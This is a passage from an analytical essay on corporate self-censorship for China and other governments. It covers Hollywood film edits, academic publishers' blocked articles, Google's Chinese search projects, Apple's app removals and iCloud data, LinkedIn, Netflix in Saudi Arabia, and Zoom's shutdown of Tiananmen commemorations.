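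The change is visible on screen, but the evidence for the motive comes from unnamed insiders. The studio MGM had gone bankrupt in 2010, and its insiders told the magazine Vulture that MGM could risk angering China but Sony, which took over distribution, could not. The Los Angeles Times reported that Chinese diplomats had raised the matter through a production company with offices in the United States and China. If both reports are right, the studio was responding to pressure and protecting its other business, since a film about Americans fighting off an invasion was unlikely to open in China anyway.

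Paramount executives had the filmmakers rewrite a scene in *World War Z* (2013) in which characters discuss where a zombie plague began, so that the characters no longer pointed to China. An unnamed executive told the trade publication The Wrap that this was a minor plot point and that the studio would want a Chinese release. China never gave the film a release date. The censors may have disliked the zombies, or they may still have objected to the film's star, Brad Pitt, for his role in *Seven Years in Tibet*.

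Max Brooks, who wrote the novel, thought the point mattered. He had chosen China because he needed a government that could suppress news of the plague while it spread. He refused to cut those chapters from the book and gave up a Chinese edition. The film left out his argument about censorship, and the studio gained nothing from the change.

The evidence is much weaker for *Doctor Strange* (2016). The hero's teacher is Tibetan in Marvel's comics, but in the film she is Celtic and played by Tilda Swinton. C. Robert Cargill, one of the writers, said in an interview that a Tibetan character might have alienated a billion people and led China to refuse the film. Days later he said this was his own justification and that he had taken no part in casting. The director, Scott Derrickson, said instead that he wanted to avoid the stereotypes of the wise old Asian man and the sinister Asian woman. Cargill's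 remark shows that a writer had Beijing in mind, but it doesn't establish why Marvel cast Swinton.

In the original *Top Gun* (1986), Tom Cruise's jacket carried the flags of Japan and Taiwan. In the 2019 trailer for *Top Gun: Maverick*, viewers noticed that vaguely similar shapes had replaced them. Paramount, which was working on the film with the Chinese technology company Tencent, made no comment, and nobody else involved explained the change. Observers therefore inferred the motive from the altered jacket and Tencent's involvement.

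Tencent withdrew from *Top Gun: Maverick*, reportedly because it feared that Chinese officials would object to a film celebrating the American military. When Paramount released the film in May 2022, the Taiwanese flag was back on Maverick's jacket. The film never opened in China and earned almost $1.5 billion elsewhere.

In a rare open admission from Germany, two producers of *Berlin, I Love You* (2019) confirmed that they had removed a segment by the dissident artist Ai Weiwei because of his standing with the Chinese government.

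### Apple's television service

Apple launched its streaming service in 2019 without offering it in mainland China, so Chinese censors have no say over its programs. But the company assembles most of its iPhones in China, and mainland China, Hong Kong and Taiwan together brought in about 19 percent of its revenue in the 2023 fiscal year. If Apple avoids criticizing China in its programs, it is probably doing so to protect its phone business.

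BuzzFeed News reported in October 2019 that in early 2018 Apple executives had told the makers of some shows to avoid portraying China in a poor light. Its unnamed sources said the guidance came from Eddy Cue, who ran Apple's services, and Morgan Wandell, who led the development of international programs. The sources linked the guidance to Chinese regulators' shutdown of Apple's online book and film stores in 2016.

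Four years later, Apple and the comedian Jon Stewart ended his current affairs program, *The Problem with Jon Stewart*, shortly before recording was due to start on a third season. Stewart had told his staff that Apple executives were concerned about planned segments on China and AI, the New York Times reported. A Republican and a Democrat in Congress wrote to Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, to ask whether China had been a factor.

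Apple declined to comment on the BuzzFeed report and never publicly explained why Stewart's program ended. In July 2019, Cue responded to earlier stories about interference by telling British GQ that he and Cook had never sent notes on scripts. That denial could be true even if Apple gave general guidance before the scripts were written.

There is also a good argument that China was only part of the dispute with Stewart. In April 2024 he said on air that Apple had asked him not to interview Lina Khan, then head of the Federal Trade Commission, which helps enforce American competition law. Apple also had commercial interests in AI. A company that didn't want its talk show to create trouble with any government or business partner would have behaved in much the same way. No published document settles the question, and nobody has shown that Beijing asked for anything.

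### Does content follow revenue?

The 2012 agreement suddenly made the Chinese market more valuable to studios, for reasons unrelated to any one film. Researchers can therefore use it to test whether films in general changed as the market's value rose, which individual cases can't show.

Adler and Fuchs studied 1,946 films, almost all American, released from 2004 to 2019. They measured how closely a film's market share in the United States matched its share in Western Europe and in Hong Kong. Hong Kong has mostly Chinese audiences but no quota, so its ticket sales give a rough idea of Chinese taste. After 2012, the link between American and Western European results became 90 percent stronger, while the link between American and Hong Kong results became 45 percent weaker. Adler and Fuchs interpret this as a sign that studios were making films that appealed more to Chinese viewers and less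 to Western ones.

Adler and Fuchs found no such split among R-rated films, which Chinese censors almost never approve, or among comedies and crime films. Only films with a reasonable chance of getting into China seem to have changed. Studios also moved money from comedies and R-rated films to science fiction and joint productions with Chinese companies. The pursuit of revenue would explain these findings well, but Adler and Fuchs acknowledge that they can't separate the influence of audiences' tastes from that of censors' tastes.

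Hermosilla, Gutiérrez-Navratil and Prieto-Rodríguez (2017), in *Can Emerging Markets Tilt Global Product Design?*, avoided that problem by studying the skin color of leading actors, which they believed censors didn't care about. Many Chinese consumers prefer pale skin, as the country's large market for whitening creams suggests. The researchers ranked about 3,300 films by how closely they resembled those that China usually admits. In the top tenth, the 2012 agreement increased the use of pale-skinned stars by about 8 percent, mostly among actresses. Studios appear to have made this change to please audiences, without pressure from the state.

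Other trends are harder to attribute to China. Qi and Leung's *Globalization and the Rise of Action Movies in Hollywood* reports that action and adventure films grew from less than a third of box-office revenue in the late 1990s to almost 60 percent in 2019. It attributes much of this growth to foreign markets, above all China, because action films cross language barriers easily. But the trend began long before China was an important market for Hollywood. An opinion article in the South China Morning Post dates the disappearance of Chinese villains to the period after 2011, when China's annual box office passed $2 billion. The timing is consistent with Chinese influence, but other changes in those years could also explain the disappearance.

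None of these studies measures political content, which worries Beijing's critics most. Xuhao Pan, Tim Groseclose and Tyler Cowen come closer by estimating which American films China kept out between 1994 and 2019. Marginal Revolution's *Censorship of U.S. Movies in China* (2023) summarizes their results. For a film with an even chance of being banned, occult content raised the chance to 67 percent, and an R rating raised it to 70 percent. The effects of Tibet, anti-communism and individualism as themes fell just short of statistical significance, as did the effect of casting Richard Gere, an actor known for supporting Tibet.

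Self-censorship can make a forbidden subject look less important in the data. China's censors may seem to care more about ghosts than about Tibet, probably because studios had almost stopped making films about Tibet, which left the researchers with too few to measure.

### Did studios become bolder when the money shrank?

If revenue from China explains studios' caution, they should have become bolder as that revenue fell. In 1998 *Titanic* earned about a third of China's box office revenue, according to CGTN (2025), the state broadcaster's international channel. By the early 2020s Chinese studios could make their own spectacles, and officials were approving fewer American films. TheWrap's *China to 'Moderately Reduce' Number of US Film Imports in Response to Tariffs* (2025) reported that Hollywood had reduced its reliance on China even before Beijing announced further cuts.

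Studios turned down some requests in those years. Sony reportedly refused to remove the Statue of Liberty from the climax of *Spider-Man: No Way Home* (2021), which then earned about $1.9 billion without a Chinese release. Disney refused to cut a kiss between two women from *Lightyear* (2022), although China and several other countries objected. These decisions, like the restored flag on Cruise's jacket, suggest that studios make fewer concessions when they expect less revenue from China.

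The evidence is thin, however. None of the three films is about Chinese politics, and removing a national monument from the climax of a film would have cost far more than trimming a line. American audiences and politicians had also become less tolerant of such edits. In December 2022 Congress barred the Pentagon from helping films that change their content to satisfy Chinese censors. Disney remained cautious in Hong Kong, where its streaming service left out an episode of *The Simpsons* that jokes about Tiananmen Square and another that mentions forced labor in China. The company didn't say whether anyone had ordered this.

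On April 10, 2025, during the tariff war, the China Film Administration said it would "moderately reduce" American imports. CGTN reported that Disney's shares fell almost 7 percent that day and Warner Bros. Discovery's more than 12 percent, though the whole American market was falling. The cut turned out to be mild, which made the announcement a weaker natural experiment than it first appeared. *Thunderbolts\**, a Marvel film that already had approval, was due to open in China weeks later. Disney's *Zootopia 2* opened that November and earned more in China than in North America.

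Hollywood still had a market in China in 2026, though a smaller one. *China's 2026 summer movie season box office reaches $1.75 billion* (Jiang, 2026) reports that Chinese films took 71.71 percent of the season's ticket sales, while a new Spider-Man film and *The Odyssey* came fourth and fifth. *China's summer box office hits 12.5B yuan, maintains growth momentum* (Zhang, 2026) puts total sales at $1.84 billion, so imported films sold about $520 million of tickets. Even if every imported film had earned its foreign producers 25 percent of ticket sales, they would have shared only about $130 million.

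A single success in China can still change a studio's year. Li (2026), in *Will a star-studded lineup boost China's box office at year end?*, reports that Marvel's *Avengers: Doomsday* set a record for first-day advance sales of an imported film when booking opened in early December. It opens in China on December 16, two days before North America. In August, CRI's *수입 영화 강세… 해외 제작사들, 중국 시장 맞춤 전략 우선* (2026), from the Korean-language service of China's state radio, reported that imports were having a strong year and that foreign producers were putting adaptation to the Chinese market first. Chinese state media have an interest in saying so, but the earlier Chinese release of *Avengers* suggests there is some truth to it.

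It is too early to judge how the 2025 announcement affected scripts, because most films now in cinemas were already in development. The earlier decline is more informative, and it seems to have changed how studios answer requests for cuts more than which subjects they choose. Studios can still fear losing the Chinese market after most of their revenue from it has gone. Rance Pow, the president of a film consultancy, called China "too great an opportunity to disregard and too unpredictable to rely on." The executive who approves a script has to guess what Beijing will allow three years later, and the chance of another *Zootopia 2* is worth keeping open. Companies with theme parks in China also still have those to protect when ticket sales fall.

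### The films nobody made

All of this evidence comes from films that were made. People can discover a late edit by comparing two versions, as with the flags on Cruise's jacket, or through an insider's leak, but a story that an executive turns down in a meeting leaves almost no trace. Michael Berry, who directs the Center for Chinese Studies at the University of California, Los Angeles, told PEN America that the big story is "what is not ever even getting greenlit."

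Suppose writers pitch ten films that Beijing would dislike. The studio rejects seven, has two rewritten before filming and digitally alters the tenth after filming. Outsiders will probably learn only about the tenth, which kept most of its original content. Published cases therefore understate both how often and how heavily studios censor themselves. The bias is probably large, because changes cost the least early on, when they also leave the least evidence.

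A second bias leads people to overstate China's influence. Studios reject most pitches for ordinary reasons, and a writer whose film about Tibet went nowhere may blame China when the script was weak. Journalists also like to cite China as the explanation, as the argument over *Doctor Strange* showed. Beijing may therefore have had less to do with some of the famous cases than people think, even if there is more self-censorship overall than the list of cases implies. Refusals are also hard to count, because a studio that quietly ignores a consultant's warning doesn't make headlines as Tarantino did when he wouldn't recut *Once Upon a Time in Hollywood* for China.

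A fall in scandals is therefore as hard to interpret as a fall in boycotts. Finished films from major studios on subjects that Beijing forbids would be a better sign of boldness. There were three in 1997, but people in the industry told PEN America in 2020 that no major studio would make any of them again.

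## How publishers and technology companies respond to removal demands

Film censors rarely put an objection in writing, so outsiders often have to guess why a studio made a cut. Publishers and technology companies more often receive an explicit demand to block certain articles, remove an app or take down an episode. Sometimes two companies get nearly the same demand and respond differently, which makes it easier to work out why.

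### Two publishers in the same year

In August 2017 Cambridge University Press blocked readers in China from 315 articles and book reviews in *The China Quarterly*, a leading journal of Chinese studies. The University of Cambridge, which the press is part of, said the press had received a clear order from its Chinese importer. It said the press had complied reluctantly and temporarily, to protect access to the vast majority of its journal articles.

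The journal's editor, Tim Pringle, publicly objected and linked to a full list of the blocked titles. More than 1,000 people supported a petition against the block, according to Scroll.in's *Cambridge University Press does a U-turn, unblocks over 300 articles*. On August 21, a few days after the news broke, the university's academic leadership and the press restored all the blocked titles and made them free to read. In *Updated message from the editor*, Pringle wrote that the decision came after "a justifiably intense reaction from the global academic community."

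That November the Financial Times found that Springer Nature, a much larger publisher based in Germany, had blocked at least 1,000 articles in China. They came from two political science journals and contained keywords such as Tibet, Taiwan and Cultural Revolution, according to The Bookseller. Springer Nature said the block covered less than 1 percent of its content and that refusing could have meant losing all of SpringerLink, its online library, in China. STM Publishing News' *Springer Nature blocks access to at least 1,000 articles in China* quotes the company as calling the step "deeply regrettable" but "not editorial censorship," since it didn't affect what Springer Nature published or what readers elsewhere could see. Academics delivered a petition to this publisher too, as Makley (2017) told its signatories in *Inside Higher Education*, but Springer Nature kept the block.

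Both publishers said they were removing a little content to keep the rest available. Since they described the same kind of loss (L in the earlier formula), the cost of giving way (C) probably explains much of the difference between their decisions. Cambridge University Press answers to a university whose leaders called academic freedom its overriding principle, and the protesting scholars also wrote and reviewed for the journal. Springer Nature belonged to a German publishing group and a private equity firm, which were preparing to sell shares to the public. Its critics had less influence because the company had about 3,000 journals, most of them in fields that Chinese censors ignore.

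This is only one pair of cases, and the two publishers may not have had the same amount to lose. Springer Nature had far more journals at stake, and outsiders don't know how much either publisher earned from the Chinese libraries in question. But the comparison shows that protest alone wasn't enough. Springer Nature didn't reverse its decision, even though Cambridge had reversed its own in August and Springer Nature had faced a petition too.

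Cambridge doesn't seem to have suffered the general block it had feared. Within weeks its importer asked it to block articles in another journal, the *American Political Science Review*, and Cambridge refused. Chinese universities needed its scientific journals, which gave it some leverage. But a government can also restrict publications more quietly, through importers. The Japan Times (2017) reported Beijing's position that the companies importing foreign publications must check the content themselves, and an importer can decline to buy. In 2018 the British publisher Taylor & Francis disclosed that Chinese importers had left 83 of its 1,466 social science and humanities journals out of the package they offered to libraries.

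### Sheffield Hallam and research on forced labor

The demand on Sheffield Hallam University concerned research itself as well as access to it in China. Laura Murphy, a professor of human rights there, led a team that traced how goods allegedly made with Uyghur forced labor reached Western shops. The BBC's *China intimidated UK university to ditch human rights research, documents show*, published in November 2025, describes the dispute using internal documents that Murphy obtained through a legal request for her personal data.

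In August 2022 China blocked the university's websites and disabled its email, so students in China couldn't reach the enrollment pages. Its Chinese intake, 500 in 2018, had already fallen sharply during the pandemic and had not recovered. The university earned £3.8 million from China and Hong Kong in the 2021/22 academic year, about 1 percent of its income. In April 2024 staff reported that "things in Beijing have kicked off." Three men whom the university described as officers of the "National Security Service" had visited its office in China. They questioned a local employee about the research for two hours, in a threatening tone, and made clear that it had to stop.

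Keeping the Chinese business and publishing the research were "untenable bedfellows," according to an email sent that July. In August officials decided to end the work despite "significant offers of continued funding." In September the university told the security officers that it wouldn't publish the final report. Relations improved immediately, according to an internal summary. When Murphy returned from a career break in early 2025, administrators told her she couldn't continue her research on forced labor in China.

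Sheffield Hallam University's *University statement on academic freedom* (2025) denies that the decision was based on commercial interests in China. It calls China an insignificant market for the university, which enrolled only 73 students from there in 2024/25, and says the university made no "proactive contact" with Chinese security services. The statement cites a complex set of circumstances, including the lack of professional indemnity insurance. Smart Shirts, a Hong Kong clothing supplier, had sued for libel over a report by Murphy's unit, and the insurers had stopped covering defamation claims against the university's entire social research institute.

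The university had a real insurance problem and could reasonably hesitate to publish without cover. But that doesn't explain why officials weighed the research against Chinese business in their emails, or why they told the security officers what they had decided. The low student numbers don't rule out a commercial motive either, because the university itself said the block had hurt recruitment. The documents suggest several motives. By 2024, fear for the employee in China may have mattered more than tuition fees, because the university could write off £3.8 million but couldn't protect someone whom Chinese security officers were questioning.

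Murphy threatened to take the university to court under England's Higher Education (Freedom of Speech) Act 2023. According to Leigh Day's *Sheffield Hallam University, recognising its failure to protect academic freedom* (2025), the university reversed its decision shortly after it released the documents. Leigh Day represented Murphy, so it has an interest in that account, but the university apologized and later approved her latest research. By then it had laid off her team and returned unspent money to the funders. Leigh Day also says the university had removed the team's work from its website, which would have affected readers in every country.

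Cambridge reversed its decision within days because everyone could see the list of missing articles. Sheffield Hallam took more than a year to reverse its decision to end the research, because outsiders couldn't see that a report was missing. Police later referred the case to counter-terrorism officers under a law against assisting foreign intelligence services. The BBC's *China academic intimidation claim referred to counter-terrorism police* adds that China isn't known to have a body called the National Security Service, so it remains unclear who the visitors were.

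### Google enters, leaves and tries to return

Google made the most detailed public case for accepting censorship. In January 2006 it launched Google.cn, a search engine that left out results banned in China. A few weeks later, the company's vice president for communications explained the decision to a congressional committee (Schrage, 2006, *Testimony of Google Inc*).

Google had offered Chinese-language search from servers abroad since 2000. Filtering at China's borders made Google.com unreachable about 10 percent of the time, and its pages took more than seven times as long to load as those of its Chinese rival Baidu. Between 2003 and 2005, Baidu's share of the market rose from 2.5 percent to 46 percent, while Google's fell below 30 percent. Google could fix the delays only by putting servers inside China, which required a license that obliged it to filter its results.

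Google estimated that filtering would remove results from fewer than 2 percent of searches. It promised to tell users whenever it removed links, to keep the unfiltered Google.com available, and to keep services that hold personal data, such as Gmail, out of China.

Counting failed searches overstates what Chinese users gained from Google's censored service. Suppose they make 1,000 searches. On Google.com about 100 fail, while on Google.cn fewer than 20 return incomplete results. Most of the 100 failures are searches for things like weather or games, which Baidu could have handled, but the incomplete results are concentrated on subjects the government wants to hide. Google had a better reply to this objection than the 2 percent figure. Politically sensitive searches often failed on Google.com as well, because the border filters stopped them.

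Independent evidence from that year supported part of Google's case. Human Rights Watch's *Race to the Bottom* found that Yahoo censored its Chinese search engine about as heavily as Baidu did, and that Google and Microsoft's MSN censored much less. In July 2006 Yahoo began telling Chinese users about its filtering, perhaps in response to criticism of its secrecy. So a company that stayed in China could offer more than its local rivals, but only if it made an effort to.

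The arrangement lasted four years. Google's *A new approach to China* (2010), published that January, reported that hackers operating from China had stolen some of the company's intellectual property and tried to read the email of Chinese human rights activists. It also complained of growing limits on online speech over the previous year and said Google would no longer censor Google.cn. By March, Chinese officials had told the company that self-censorship was "a non-negotiable legal requirement." Google then redirected its Chinese users to an uncensored site in Hong Kong.

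Chinese officials threatened not to renew Google's license. According to Index on Censorship's *Google adopt "new approach" in Chinese censorship battle* (2010), Google replaced the automatic redirect with a page that users had to click through. The government renewed the license that July, so even a company in open dispute with Beijing could get a small compromise. But Google's share of the Chinese search market fell from about a third at the end of 2009 to a few percent over the next several years, and China blocked nearly all its services in 2014.

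In spring 2017 Google began planning to return to China. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, met Wang Huning, a senior Communist Party leader, on a trip there that December. In August 2018 The Intercept revealed Dragonfly, a secret Google project to build a censored search app for Android phones. The app would remove banned websites and return no results for blacklisted phrases. Google planned to run it through a joint venture. Only a few hundred of Google's 88,000 employees knew about the project.

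China had more than 750 million internet users by then, which explains Google's interest. But a company that returns to a market has to accept any rules the government has made since it left, and the planned service would have given users less protection than Google.cn had. In 2006 Google had presented its filtered site as an addition to Google.com, which Chinese users could still usually reach, but by 2018 most of them no longer could.

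Employees protested once they learned of the project, and members of Congress questioned Pichai about it, but a dispute with Google's privacy team may have been decisive. The Intercept's *Google’s Secret China Project “Effectively Ended” After Internal Confrontation* (2018) describes how engineers collected searches from 265.com, a Chinese web directory that Google owned, to find out what people in China looked for and which results the firewall would block. The engineers hadn't told the privacy team, whose approval they needed. The team found out from the press and confronted the executives in charge. Google then cut off the engineers' access to the data, and without it they couldn't make the search results accurate.

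This account rests on unnamed sources, and Google didn't comment, but the outcome is on the record. In July 2019 a Google vice president, Karan Bhatia, told a Senate hearing that the company had "terminated" Dragonfly, according to the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Senator Hawley Grills Google Exec During Judiciary Committee Hearing* (2019). BuzzFeed News' *A Google VP Told The US Senate The Company Has "Terminated"* noted that he didn't rule out other products for China. No one has shown that Google's expected revenue from China changed much between 2017 and 2019. But the drawbacks of going ahead grew after the leak, much as they did for Cambridge after Pringle drew attention to the list.

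### Apple's apps and its customers' data

Apple depends on China much more than Google did, for manufacturing as well as sales. It is also unusually easy to target, because ordinary iPhone owners in China can install apps only from its App Store. A single order to Apple can therefore cut off new downloads of an app across the country.

MacRumors (2019) reported that governments asked Apple to remove 634 apps in the second half of 2018, and that China accounted for 626 of them. Apple removed more than 500. In October 2019, Apple removed HKmap.live, which showed the location of police during Hong Kong's protests, just after the Chinese Communist Party's main newspaper attacked Apple for carrying it. Tim Cook told employees that people had used the app to target police officers, but its developers denied this.

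Later orders covered more of the apps people use to communicate privately. Fortune (2024) reported that Apple removed WhatsApp and Threads, both owned by Meta, in April 2024 after China's internet regulator cited national security, and that consultants found Telegram and Signal had also been removed. Hong Kong Free Press (2024) quoted Apple's explanation that it must obey the laws of the countries where it operates "even when we disagree." In November 2025 Apple removed two of China's largest gay dating apps, Blued and Finka, and gave much the same reason to the Associated Press, whose report Newsday carried. *Apple Removes Bitchat from China App Store Amid Regulatory Compliance Issues* (Miller, 2026) reports that by April 2026 Apple had also removed Bitchat, a messaging app that doesn't rely on a central server.

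Apple's annual counts of apps removed at China's request don't show whether political and social censorship has eased. MacRumors' *Apple Shares 2024 App Store Data* (2025) gives 1,307 removals in 2024, and Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report* gives 196 in 2025. But 1,131 of the 2024 removals were games without the license that China requires, according to heise online's *Apple's App Store transparency report*, which leaves 176 for all other reasons. If few of the 196 apps removed in 2025 were games, political and social censorship may not have eased at all. The counts also don't reflect how important each app is, so removing WhatsApp counts the same as removing an obscure puzzle game.

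Russia overtook China in 2025 as the country with the most apps removed by Apple on government demand. Apple removed seven apps in Russia in 2022, 12 in 2023, 171 in 2024 and 1,213 in 2025, according to Meduza's *Apple removed 1,213 apps at Russia’s internet regulator’s request in 2025* (2026). The 2025 figure was 59 percent of the worldwide total. Apple doesn't name the apps, but the Russian investigative outlet iStories believes most were virtual private networks (VPNs), which let people get around internet blocks. Google received 801 Russian demands to remove such services in 2025.

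The Russian figures are hard to explain by revenue, because Apple stopped selling its products in Russia in March 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine, and had little business left there to protect when it removed most of these apps. Its general policy of obeying local law wherever it runs an App Store explains them better. This policy spares managers from weighing each order and lets Apple say that it treats governments alike. In January 2025 it also removed 39 apps from its American store to comply with the law against TikTok's owner, ByteDance, and restored them in February after an executive order. But under this policy the number of removals depends mostly on how many each government requests.

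China's cybersecurity law, in force since June 2017, requires companies to store certain data inside the country. In February 2018 Apple moved its mainland Chinese customers' iCloud accounts, which hold backups, photos and email, to a service run by a company owned by the Guizhou provincial government. Apple also moved the encryption keys for those accounts to China.

The New York Times reported in 2021 that state employees ran the computers and that the Guizhou company had become the legal owner of the data. Chinese officials could therefore ask that company for records that American law would have barred Apple from giving them. Apple said it controlled the keys and had never compromised its users' security. The newspaper found that Apple had made it easier for the government to read users' data, but it found no proof that the government had done so. Outsiders can't check whether officials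 have opened an account the way they can check whether an app is missing from a store.

### LinkedIn and Netflix

LinkedIn, Microsoft's professional network, agreed to censor its Chinese service when the service launched in 2014. It attracted more than 50 million members in China, while most other foreign social networks remained blocked. In March 2021 China's internet regulator reprimanded the company for failing to control political content, and LinkedIn temporarily stopped accepting new members there. Over the following months it hid the profiles of several foreign journalists and academics from users in China, and American politicians criticized the company for doing so.

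In October 2021 LinkedIn said it would close its Chinese service, citing a "significantly more challenging operating environment" and greater compliance requirements. Its replacement, a Chinese app called InCareer, listed jobs but had no feed and didn't let members share posts or articles. LinkedIn closed InCareer in August 2023, blaming fierce competition and a weak economy. Seven years of censoring content had not given the company a secure place in the market. But its stronger local rivals might have beaten it under any rules, so one can't attribute the whole retreat to politics.

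In its best-known concession, Netflix removed an episode of *Patriot Act*, the comedian Hasan Minhaj's current affairs show, from its service in Saudi Arabia in late 2018. Minhaj had criticized Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman in the episode over the murder of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi and the war in Yemen. The Saudi telecommunications regulator had cited a cybercrime law, and Netflix said it had received a valid legal request.

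Netflix's removal of the episode in Saudi Arabia, which the Financial Times reported on January 1, 2019, achieved little for the Saudi government. Saudis could still watch the episode on YouTube, and the dispute brought it worldwide attention. Netflix's chief executive, Reed Hastings, later defended the decision, saying that the company was in the entertainment business and wasn't trying to do "truth to power." He also argued that complying had let Netflix keep shows with gay characters available in the kingdom. The bargain may well have served Saudi viewers, since they lost an episode they could see elsewhere and kept series they might not have found legally on any other service. They would have been worse off if YouTube had removed the episode too.

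In early 2020 Netflix disclosed that it had removed only nine titles at governments' request in its history, several of them in Singapore and some in democracies. That is far fewer than Apple's total, and it suggests that one concession doesn't necessarily lead to many more. But the Gulf states did return with a broader complaint in September 2022, when they told Netflix to remove content that violated "Islamic and societal values" and threatened legal action.

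### Whether to stay or leave

Companies that stay usually argue that their users would have access to less if they left. They say local rivals would take over, censor more and feel less pressure to improve. Springer Nature similarly argued that a ban on distributing its research would not serve scholars, according to Times Higher Education's *Nature publisher bows to Chinese censorship* (2017). Tim Cook defended Apple's presence in China in 2017 by saying that "nothing ever changes from the sideline."

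Critics reply that each concession invites another demand, from the same government or a different one. The employee who exposed Dragonfly feared that what Google did in China would "become a template for many other nations." Patrick Poon of Amnesty International said the project would signal that nobody would bother to challenge the censorship any more. In *The UK’s China researchers need more courage*, Dunning (2026) accepts that access matters but argues that understanding China takes more of the research that the Chinese Communist Party considers contentious.

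These arguments can both be right, because the first is about what users have today and the second is about what they'll have later. Suppose a foreign service in a censored market can answer 60 of every 100 politically sensitive questions, and its local rival can answer 40. If the foreign company leaves, users lose 20 answers. But if it stays and stops answering five more questions every year while its rival doesn't change, after four years users get no more from it than from the local service, and from then on they get less. If the government instead tightens its demands on both companies equally, the gap stays at 20 and users still benefit from the foreign company's presence.

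In Human Rights Watch's findings from 2006, Google compared favorably with Baidu. In 2023 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, compared Baidu with Microsoft's Bing, by then the only major foreign search engine operating in China. Baidu had more censorship rules, but Bing's rules on political subjects were broader and affected more search results. The two studies covered different foreign companies and used different tests, so they don't show that any one service got worse. But the 2023 comparison shows that a foreign company can censor politics more than a local one does. A foreign company may have weaker connections to officials and a poorer sense of what they will tolerate, which gives it reason to be more cautious.

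The claim that concessions cause further demands is harder to test. Removals in Russia rose from seven to 1,213 in three years, which fits the claim closely. But Russia was also blocking YouTube, WhatsApp and Telegram in this period, and it would probably have demanded far more VPN removals even if Apple had resisted the early orders. Controls tightened during the four years when Google complied. Cambridge refused its first demand and received another within weeks. Sheffield Hallam's own documents record that giving way brought immediate relief. The safer conclusion is that governments ask for more when their own priorities change, and that companies with a record of complying find the next request harder to refuse.

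Censorship in China did not loosen after Google left in 2010. The government tightened its controls and passed the cybersecurity law, and Baidu faced less competition. Users who could afford a VPN and were willing to take the risk could still reach uncensored search, but everyone else had to rely on local services. The benefits were mostly outside China. Google stopped taking part in censorship, and employees could cite its refusal as a precedent when they opposed Dragonfly. These gains were worthwhile, but they did little for people in China who wanted to read about censored subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown.

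The companies that left China did well afterward. Google's parent company had revenue of $350 billion in 2024, compared with Google's $29 billion in 2010, and closing InCareer had little effect on Microsoft. But companies tend to leave when they have little to lose. Analysts thought that China provided only 1 or 2 percent of Google's revenue in 2010, and LinkedIn was struggling against local competitors. Their experience is weak evidence of what would happen to Apple, which would risk its manufacturing as well as its sales. Apple's success in China likewise doesn't show that companies less dependent on the country needed to stay.

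Both arguments are mainly about access to information, but the worst harm to individual users came from stored data. Human Rights Watch found that Yahoo had given the Chinese authorities information about four government critics, who were then tried and convicted. Time in prison can't be undone, whereas users can sometimes get around a missing search result and a company can restore an article. Google had decided in 2006 to keep Gmail out of China because of this risk. Attackers who targeted activists' accounts in late 2009 had to break in from outside. They got into only two accounts, where they saw subject lines and account details but no messages.

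## How a rule for one country reaches users elsewhere

When Netflix removed the *Patriot Act* episode in Saudi Arabia, viewers elsewhere could still watch it. But many restrictions also affect users or speech outside the country that demanded them. This spillover usually happens in one of three ways.

A rule for one country can reach users elsewhere in three ways. If a company runs the same software and data for everyone, a filter written for one country can also affect users in others. An employee or supplier within a government's reach, such as a printing firm, may handle work meant for customers abroad. A company may also choose to offer a single global version because separate ones would cost more. Managers usually choose a single version knowingly, but a shared product or shared staff can affect users abroad in ways that managers never approved.

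### Zoom and the Tiananmen commemorations

In September 2019 the Chinese government shut off Zoom, the American video-calling service, without warning. Zoom had multinational customers who needed it in China, and about a third of its developers worked there, according to Fortune's *Zoom's censorship stumble is a familiar narrative for tech* (2020). Its chief executive, Eric Yuan, met officials in China that October.

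Zoom's *Our Perspective on the DOJ Complaint* (2020) describes the "rectification plan" the company offered the Chinese government. Zoom would follow China's rules on verifying users' identities, store Chinese users' data in China and appoint an employee to handle police requests. The plan also included technology to detect and shut down illegal meetings hosted in China, but Zoom said it never developed that technology. The government restored the service on November 17.

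During the pandemic, Zoom grew from 10 million daily meeting participants at the end of 2019 to 300 million by April 2020. Its users included Chinese dissidents abroad. In May 2020 Chinese officials told Zoom that people were planning large online meetings for June 4, the anniversary of the 1989 Tiananmen massacre. They said the meetings were illegal in China and demanded that Zoom end them and close the hosts' accounts.

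The activist group Humanitarian China held its commemoration on May 31. On June 7 its account displayed a message that Zoom had shut the account down, according to The Washington Times (2020). The press had reported the story by June 11, when Zoom published *Improving Our Policies as We Continue to Enable Global Collaboration* (2020).

Zoom said its American staff had checked participants' internet addresses and found many in mainland China. It could not block participants by country, so it ended three of the four meetings and suspended or closed their hosts' accounts. It left one later meeting alone because nobody from mainland China had joined, although Chinese officials wanted that one stopped too. Zoom said it had been wrong to close accounts outside the mainland and restored them. It promised that Chinese requests would no longer affect anyone outside mainland China, that it would soon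 be able to block participants by location, and that it would publish a policy on government requests.

By this account, the spillover happened because Zoom's shared product lacked a feature. But in a criminal complaint unsealed on December 18, 2020, American prosecutors also put much of the blame on an employee. The U.S. Department of Justice's *China-Based Executive at U.S. Telecommunications Company Charged with Disrupting Video Meetings* identifies him as Xinjiang Jin, the company's main contact with Chinese police and intelligence services.

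Prosecutors allege that Jin's associates created fake accounts, some in the names of dissidents, and fabricated evidence that the meetings promoted terrorism or child pornography. Jin allegedly used this evidence to persuade executives in the United States to end meetings and close accounts. Chinese police also detained at least one person who had planned to speak. The two conspiracy charges, over harassment and the misuse of people's identifying information, carry a maximum of 10 years in prison. Jin was not in American custody, and no court has tested the allegations.

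Zoom's original June statement, reproduced in Marketplace's *Critics say Zoom is exporting Chinese censorship* (2020), said it had closed two American accounts. On the day of the complaint, Zoom revised the number to four. It had already dismissed Jin. Zoom said its investigation had found that he shared some user data with Chinese authorities, and that fewer than ten of the people affected were outside China.

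In 2023 prosecutors added nine defendants, including six Chinese police officers and two internet regulator officials. Prosecutors allege that the group had targeted a dissident in New York since 2018 (U.S. Department of Justice, *Eight Chinese Government Officials Charged with Directing Employee*). Jin allegedly moved that person's meetings to a "quarantine zone," a server known to respond slowly. If so, the spillover to users outside China began before China blocked Zoom and well before the company became famous.

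Senior managers knew about part of this. CyberScoop's *Zoom executives knew about key elements of plan to censor Chinese activists* describes a May 2020 email in which Jin warned Yuan and other executives that June 4 was a sensitive date. Zoom had restricted Chinese employees' access to American users' data that spring, but prosecutors allege that colleagues still gave Jin such data at least three times simply because he asked.

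Zoom therefore had to do more than block participants by location. It later restricted China-based employees' access to its global network and required approval from its American legal department for how it handled every government request. It also stopped selling its service directly in China.

### Bing's missing images and suggestions

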